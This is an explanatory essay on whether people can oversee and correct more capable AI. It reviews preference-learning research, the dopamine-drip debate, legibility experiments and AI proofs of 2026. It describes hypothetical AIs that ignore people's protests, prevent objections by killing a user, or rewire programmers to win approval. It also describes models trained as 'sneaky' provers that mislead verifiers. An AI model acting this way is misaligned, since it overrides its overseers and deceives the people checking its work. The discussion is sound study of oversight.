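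Suppose Ana tells a shopping system what to buy every week. She nearly always chooses the cheapest brand, but one week she orders the more expensive of two identical bags of rice. The system can reasonably guess that she misread the label and buy the cheaper one. As it learns more about her, it obeys her less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. Someone who makes many mistakes benefits more from this in the end, but the system takes longer to learn what that person wants.

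This can easily go wrong, though, if Ana also cares about avoiding plastic and the system doesn't track that. When she orders milk in an expensive glass bottle, the system treats this as another mistake and sends her the cheap plastic one. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot missing some of the things a person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. A robot that tracked extra things the person didn't care about was too obedient, if anything, but still did better than the one that always obeyed. They recommend having robots track more things rather than fewer, so that their errors lean towards obedience.

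They also found a way for a robot to notice that its model of a person is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders without question and checks whether each would make sense under some set of preferences it can represent. If many wouldn't, its model is probably too simple, and it should keep obeying. Ana, for example, might choose a brand that is both more expensive and less tasty than another, which no combination of price and taste could explain. An AI that finds people's instructions senseless should therefore question its own understanding of those people before it blames their reasoning.

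A better reasoner can't work out how much weight to give people's words just by watching them more closely. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that you can't separate people's wishes from their mistakes from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a set of wishes and a planner, which turns those wishes into actions and includes all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any set of wishes, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wishes.

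For example, a man says he is on a diet but eats cake every night. He may want to be thin and have a weak will, or he may want cake and be good at getting it. Or he may hate cake but be so perfectly bad at planning that he always does the opposite of what he wants. All three accounts predict the same behavior, and so does the theory that he has no wishes and just eats cake. What he says about his diet doesn't settle the question either, because speech is also behavior, and a perfectly bad planner would say the wrong thing.

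Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the same evidence by preferring the simplest, but that doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe it. A programmer can turn any account of a person into its reverse, with opposite wishes and an opposite planner, by adding only a couple of minus signs. The theory that the man has no wishes is probably even shorter than the true one, which would have to include how much his willpower drops when he is tired and many other details.

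An AI that acted on the wrong account of people's wishes could do great harm. Whatever it did, some set of wishes would fit everything it had seen and make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs some assumptions about people that it can't learn by watching them. People must already share such assumptions, since they mostly agree about when somebody is being foolish. One example is Grandy's principle of humanity, that other people think much as we do.

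It is easier to judge whether a person's factual claims are true than whether he is good at getting what he wants. An AI can check a man's claim that a shop closes at six by going there at six. But to conclude that he is bad at getting what he wants, it has to assume something about what he wants, and that assumption might be wrong.

### What a protest shows

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses an example that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had used in the *New Yorker*. An AI that is supposed to make people as happy as possible decides to put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. People protest that they don't want this, and the AI does it anyway. Loosemore argues that no superintelligence would behave like this.

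Such an AI would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities can be wrong, and that it often has to stop thinking before it has considered everything. If nearly everyone affected by a conclusion said it was mistaken, the AI would have overwhelming evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. To carry on regardless, it would have to follow what Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and treat its conclusions as beyond question, even though it knew it was fallible.

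His best argument is in a longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. If the AI ignores massive evidence against its plan now, it has presumably ignored such evidence before. A machine that had done so since it was first switched on would have learned too little to become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Bensinger reply that the AI needn't have made any mistake of reasoning. A commenter in the discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* explains how. The AI understands and believes the protests, and works out that its programmers now regard its goal as an error. But they built it to produce a brain state they mistook for happiness, and nothing it has learned makes the drip any less effective at producing that state. Another commenter calls this goal "B001", to stress that it is only what the code defines.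 The AI may realise that people would prefer it to pursue a different goal, B002, but switching wouldn't help it achieve B001.

In Yudkowsky's version, the AI completely trusts what people tell it about their wishes but gives those wishes no weight in deciding what to do. An AI with a badly chosen goal can therefore give people's words little weight in its actions, as in the fifth step of the pessimistic argument, even if the third and fourth steps are false.

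The off-switch game helps explain the disagreement. Maria's objection matters to the robot because it is trying to do what is good for her, and she knows something about that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot treated her as just part of its surroundings, her switching it off would be like a lightning strike. An AI pursuing B001 is in the same position as that second robot. So Loosemore is right about a machine trying to find out what makes people happy, but if the machine is trying to bring about a brain state, Yudkowsky and Bensinger are right.

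Making the AI try to avoid objections would not fix this, because an objection is useful to an AI only as information about what people want. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a wish-granting machine with a regret button, which makes any future in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely. The user makes a wish, sees it going wrong and reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills him. The machine has prevented his objection without preventing the outcome he objected to.

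Programmers could also require the AI to check its plans with them. According to Loosemore, Yudkowsky thought checking was an extremely good idea but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore answers that an AI that has to ask before it acts would have to ask before rewiring anybody, and that the scenario works only if its designers rank efficiency above asking. His answer seems right for an AI with a firm rule to ask first, but it doesn't help if the AI's aim is to hear a "yes", because it could get one by altering the programmers.

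One participant in the online discussion suggested that Loosemore was really objecting to infallible goals, and compared two of them. An AI told to make people's brain chemistry match a sample can't learn from anyone that it has misunderstood, because nothing they say about happiness is about brain chemistry. An AI told to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy can learn that it misunderstood the programmers, but it can't be argued into listening to everyone else as well.

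Loosemore agreed in that discussion that some planning mechanisms would lead to the behaviour Yudkowsky feared, but he thought a machine with such a mechanism would behave too incoherently to ever outsmart people. They therefore still disagree about whether a system with a crude, rigid goal can become very capable. The comparison with contraception is some evidence that it can, since ignoring what evolution "intended" doesn't make people worse at physics.

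The dopamine drip example assumes that programmers must write down what happiness is and will get it badly wrong. Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 had already made this task much easier, because it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person and would give its judgment when asked. Designers could use its answers in place of a crude formula. He adds that this shows only that people now have a fairly good description of good outcomes to give to an AI, not that GPT-4 cares about them. Designers would still have to make the AI act on that description.

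## Can people and AI systems understand each other across a gap in ability?

Even an AI that tried to do what people wanted would sometimes misunderstand them. People could correct it only if they noticed the mistake and could explain what they had meant, as they often do with one another.

### Fixing misunderstandings

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, recorded families and friends talking in 12 languages on five continents, including Mandarin, Russian and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they found 2,053 cases, or about one every 1.4 minutes, where a listener signalled that they hadn't caught or understood something and the speaker fixed the problem.

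Listeners in all 12 languages used the same three kinds of request. "Huh?" leaves the speaker to work out what went wrong. "Who?" identifies the part the listener missed. "She had a boy?" offers a guess for the speaker to confirm. People tended to use the most specific request they could. They used "Huh?" much more when there was noise or they were busy with something else, and if it didn't solve the problem, they usually asked something more precise. The request and the answer together were only about as long as the remark they fixed.

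A listener has to understand most of a remark to ask a specific question about it. Suppose a doctor says, "We'll hold the apixaban for two days before the scope." Apixaban prevents blood clots, and a patient who has taken it for years can ask, "Two days?" A patient who has never heard the word can only say "Sorry?", and the doctor has to guess which part to explain. Clearing up a misunderstanding probably gets slower as the gap between two people grows, and more of the work falls on the one who knows more. An AI could do that work easily, because rephrasing a sentence twenty times takes it very little effort.

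A misunderstanding is more dangerous when nobody notices it. Doctors say "hold" when they want a patient to stop taking a drug for a while, and a patient who thinks it means "keep taking" will go home without asking. Dingemanse and colleagues could count only the problems that listeners noticed, and they recorded people who knew each other well. Strangers online are less thorough about resolving such problems. *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, a 2025 study, found that users often started repairs but often didn't complete them.

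An AI that never made basic language errors would still need to clarify what people mean, because people leave things out. Nobody can tell from "Book a table for Friday" how many people are coming. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations in which a chatbot received a task either all at once or over several messages. The chatbots scored 39 percent lower on average when the details came in pieces. They often settled on an answer too early, then built on their wrong guesses instead of starting again. The individual messages were easy to understand, so the chatbots mostly failed by not waiting for the missing details or asking for them. Newer models may do better, and developers can train this skill separately, as they did with negation.

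### Leaders who are too clever

Differences in ability between people are much smaller than the gap the pessimistic argument describes, but researchers can measure them. Leta Hollingworth, an American psychologist who studied exceptionally gifted children in the 1920s and 1930s, thought a child could lead others only by being brighter than they were, but by no more than about 30 IQ points.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested a more detailed theory that Simonton had proposed in 1985. He assumed that people follow someone cleverer than they are, but only if the gap is no more than about 16 IQ points, because beyond that they can't understand the leader's solutions or way of talking. On his scale, which has a standard deviation of 16 instead of the usual 15, someone with an IQ of 108 could lead everyone between 92 and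 108, or 38 percent of the population. Someone with an IQ of 132 could lead only the 14 percent between 116 and 132, and someone with an IQ of 148 could lead about 2 percent.

Simonton also allowed for rivals, since a leader with an IQ of 108 would face criticism from everyone cleverer. This raised the best IQ for a leader to about 119, or 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average.

To test this, Antonakis and colleagues collected ratings of 379 middle managers from 2,905 of their subordinates, colleagues and bosses, mostly at seven multinational companies. The raters judged things like whether the manager inspired people, planned well and helped them get their work done. The researchers also had IQ scores from a 12-minute test for 171 of the managers. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The theory had predicted a peak at about 124 for these companies.

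Intelligence accounted for only about 4 percent of the differences in how people rated the managers, and fitting a straight line instead of a curve would have reduced that to almost nothing. Age, sex, personality and intelligence together accounted for 22 percent.

The study provides little evidence about Hollingworth's limit. Antonakis and colleagues didn't measure the raters' intelligence, but assumed that the average subordinate had an IQ of about 106. The managers' scores roughly followed a bell curve, so only three or four of the 171 would have been at least 30 points above that.

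The ratings also measured how people saw their managers, not whether they understood what the managers said. Antonakis and colleagues mention that the cleverest managers may have been rated lower because they seemed aloof. How well someone does the job is a separate question from both. They cite Simonton's research on American presidents, in which estimated intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of performance, although the brightest presidents won office by the narrowest margins.

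Simonton's limit depends on leaders not simplifying what they say. A manager who simplifies for a room of twenty may sound condescending to some of them and unsophisticated to others. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if simplifying worked for everyone, comprehension would stop mattering and a cleverer leader would always have the advantage. An AI usually talks to one person at a time and can adjust its explanation to suit them, so people might understand it even if they struggle to follow very clever managers.

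### Learning from a stronger player

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

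When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many ways the game could continue. Schut and colleagues compared its internal activity along the line it preferred with its activity along lines it rejected, and treated each pattern that consistently separated the two as a candidate concept. They then trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the pattern, and checked whether it played better in new positions of the same kind. Nearly 98 percent of the candidates failed this test. Schut and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the rest because they had more in common with human games than with AlphaZero's.

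Each grandmaster first tried puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them or told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47 percent) afterward. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

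In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward, Black advances a pawn to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to the square where the grandmaster would have put it. The detour looks pointless, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defence of Black's king, which makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later for two less valuable pieces. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

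The results are encouraging, but the study had only four grandmasters and no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues point out that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that the lesson may just have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. They also counted a puzzle as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, which isn't quite the same as understanding why that move works.

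Schut and colleagues warned that their explanation of the concept behind the bishop puzzle might not capture it fully, and that it wasn't clear exactly what the puzzles for that concept had in common. A person may be able to pick up an idea from examples before anyone can put it into words.

These four players rank in the top 0.004 percent of the world's rated players, so they needed to learn only the last few ideas that separate the best people from the machine. A beginner would probably learn very little from the same puzzles. For people in general to learn from a much stronger AI, some may have to learn from it directly and teach the others.

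Something similar happened in the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both him and the commentators. Professionals now train with programs of that strength. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021, and reported in 2023 that the players' decisions improved significantly after such programs appeared. The players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these were more often good.

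Some of the improvement may come from memorization, since a player can copy a program's opening without knowing why it works. But the programs give only moves and estimates of who is winning, so the players worked out for themselves any reasons they now have for those moves.

### Solutions that are hard to check

Someone who asks an AI a question may have only its written reasoning to judge the answer by. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how easily people can check such reasoning, using school mathematics problems. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

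Researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether an AI model's solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many mistakes on solutions from a more heavily trained model as on solutions from a less heavily trained one, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

The math problems stayed the same, but the model's solutions became harder for people to read because its training didn't reward clarity. So people can lose track of an AI's reasoning even on subjects they know well.

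Kirchner and colleagues then tried rewarding clarity, using a much smaller model trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones as the judge. They rewarded the large model for convincing this judge, with correct solutions when it acted as a "helpful" writer and with incorrect ones when it acted as a "sneaky" writer. They then trained a new judge on the sneaky solutions as well, so that the same tricks would no longer fool it, and repeated the process for several rounds.

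One of the problems says that Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The father is 45. A sneaky solution gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 15 × 5 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, and a hurried reader might not notice that the first should have been 3 × 3.

After this training, people could judge the model's helpful solutions about as well as the ones it had written at the start. But the model kept only about half of the improvement it had made when it was rewarded only for correct answers. People also got worse at spotting the sneaky solutions from round to round, although Kirchner and colleagues say this part of the experiment may have been flawed. Training a model to convince a careful judge also teaches it how to mislead one when it plays the sneaky role.

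The method worked when the judge had used about a thousandth of the large model's computing power in training. With a ten-thousandth, the training became unstable and the solutions were poor and hard to read. With a judge that had used as much as the large model, the solutions were accurate but also hard to read. The researchers suspect that a judge can be too weak to check the work, though they say that different settings might have helped. If they are right, people might one day be too weak to judge an AI directly and would need a chain of models in between.

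Making an AI's solutions easier to check may not make them less accurate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver only to get answers right and used a separate translator to rewrite its work so that a weaker model could check it. On school mathematics problems, the solver scored 57.0 percent and the translated solutions scored 56.9 percent. A single model that they trained in roughly the older way scored 22.3 percent. However, the models were small, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

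Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how well weak models could use the reasoning of 12 models that write it out before they answer. They gave the weak models longer and longer opening portions of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was about third in accuracy, came first, so a model can be both accurate and easy to learn from. The study tested only AI readers, and people may need different things from an explanation.

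Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution, whose correctness a reader can check, from an explanation of how the model arrived at it. Kim and Lee's translator makes the difference obvious, because its version of a solution may have little to do with how the solver worked. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a proof is just as good however its author found it, but it matters a great deal to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know the real reason.

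### Following the proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI proofs gave researchers a real gap in ability to work across, at least in parts of mathematics. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture was about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only very slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements where it grows at least as fast as *n*<sup>1+δ</sup>, for some fixed δ greater than zero.

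Mathematicians could follow the proof. Nine of them, including Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers, checked it and wrote a companion paper, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Experts called the method "clever" and "elegant" in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, which they would be unlikely to do without following it. Another mathematician, Sawin, then gave stronger evidence of understanding by improving the result. Live in the Future reports that Sawin worked out that δ can be 0.014, which means the number of pairs per point rises by about 1 percent each time the number of points doubles.

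Many of the AI proofs of early 2026 were much easier. In a few months, people and AI, separately or together, solved around 50 of Erdős's problems. According to The Decoder, several of the solutions took only a few pages or were about as hard as challenging homework. Claude's paper on the invariant subspace problem, a much more famous question, was also only five pages. A proof can be very hard to find and still be short enough for a specialist to read in a day.

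Work on matrix multiplication shows people at two stages of catching up. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the school method for multiplying two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ steps. By 2026 mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In October OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25. For grids with 10,000 rows, *n*³ is a trillion and *n*<sup>2.25</sup> is a billion. Real step counts would include large constants, though, and the method isn't meant for practical use.

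People soon had their own arguments for this. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Rafael Pass published an independent proof. OpenAI's paper covered complex numbers, and *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Kasanmascheff) mentions a separate proof that gives the same exponent for every field, meaning any number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

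In November OpenAI proved that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof is 111 pages long and comes with a partial computer check. The central idea is fairly simple, though. It uses networks of comparisons that sort a list and look for repeated entries. If somebody could multiply matrices faster than the 9/4 limit, they could combine many of these networks into one that is smaller than another theorem allows. Scott Aaronson, who studies the limits of computation, was most surprised that anyone could prove a limit above 2 at all.

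Someone who has read that account has some idea why the limit holds but hasn't checked anything. A mathematician who runs the computer check, which is written in the proof language Lean, can be confident that every step it covers is correct without knowing why anyone would think of using a sorting network. A reader can also understand the sneaky solution about Shawna's father from start to finish and still be wrong about his age.

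Checking a result is often more urgent than understanding it. Kasanmascheff reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the best exponent is 2, which would contradict OpenAI's result. Most people can't judge either argument, but they can see that a computer has checked the central part of OpenAI's and give it more weight.

A person still has to understand what the computer checked. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* points out that the Lean proof covers only methods that don't use division, while the paper makes a broader claim. The difference is small for this problem, because the mathematician Volker Strassen showed in the 1970s that division gives no real advantage in such calculations, at least in infinite number systems. But only someone who knows the field would see that. If people couldn't read the formal statement of a theorem or compare it with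 what they wanted to know, they would learn from a perfect check only that some statement was true.

Nobody seems to have replaced the November proof with a simpler one yet, as people did with the October result. By early December, the November proof had been public for less than two weeks, and a specialist reading five pages a day would need more than four working weeks to get through its 111 pages. OpenAI also released a paper about the Fourier transform on the same day as the proof. Until people catch up, their confidence in the less widely studied proofs rests mainly on computer checking.

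AI can also help people catch up. In August OpenAI published proofs for ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the company included Lean versions and a document in which the model reconstructed how it had found each proof. Mathematicians usually want this kind of account most, because it can help them solve the next problem. Lean can't check the account, so readers have to judge whether it makes sense.

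The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to classify. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes it as only the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. A computer has checked it. Ten weeks after OpenAI published it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that fluids can reach infinite speeds even without an outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao described in November. They relied heavily on AI, but they evidently knew the subject well enough to take it further. Buckmaster disputes the credit for OpenAI's proof. He says the company took up a method he was already using, which OpenAI denies. At least some of the human understanding may therefore have come before the machine's proof.

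Mathematical work is unusually easy to check, even for people who struggle to follow it, because a theorem has an exact statement and a computer can check the proof, however long it is. If an AI advises a town to close its hospital and build two clinics, no comparable check exists. Some of its claims are easy to test, such as how long the ambulances would take, but the townspeople would also have to understand the advice well enough to see whether it left out something they cared about.
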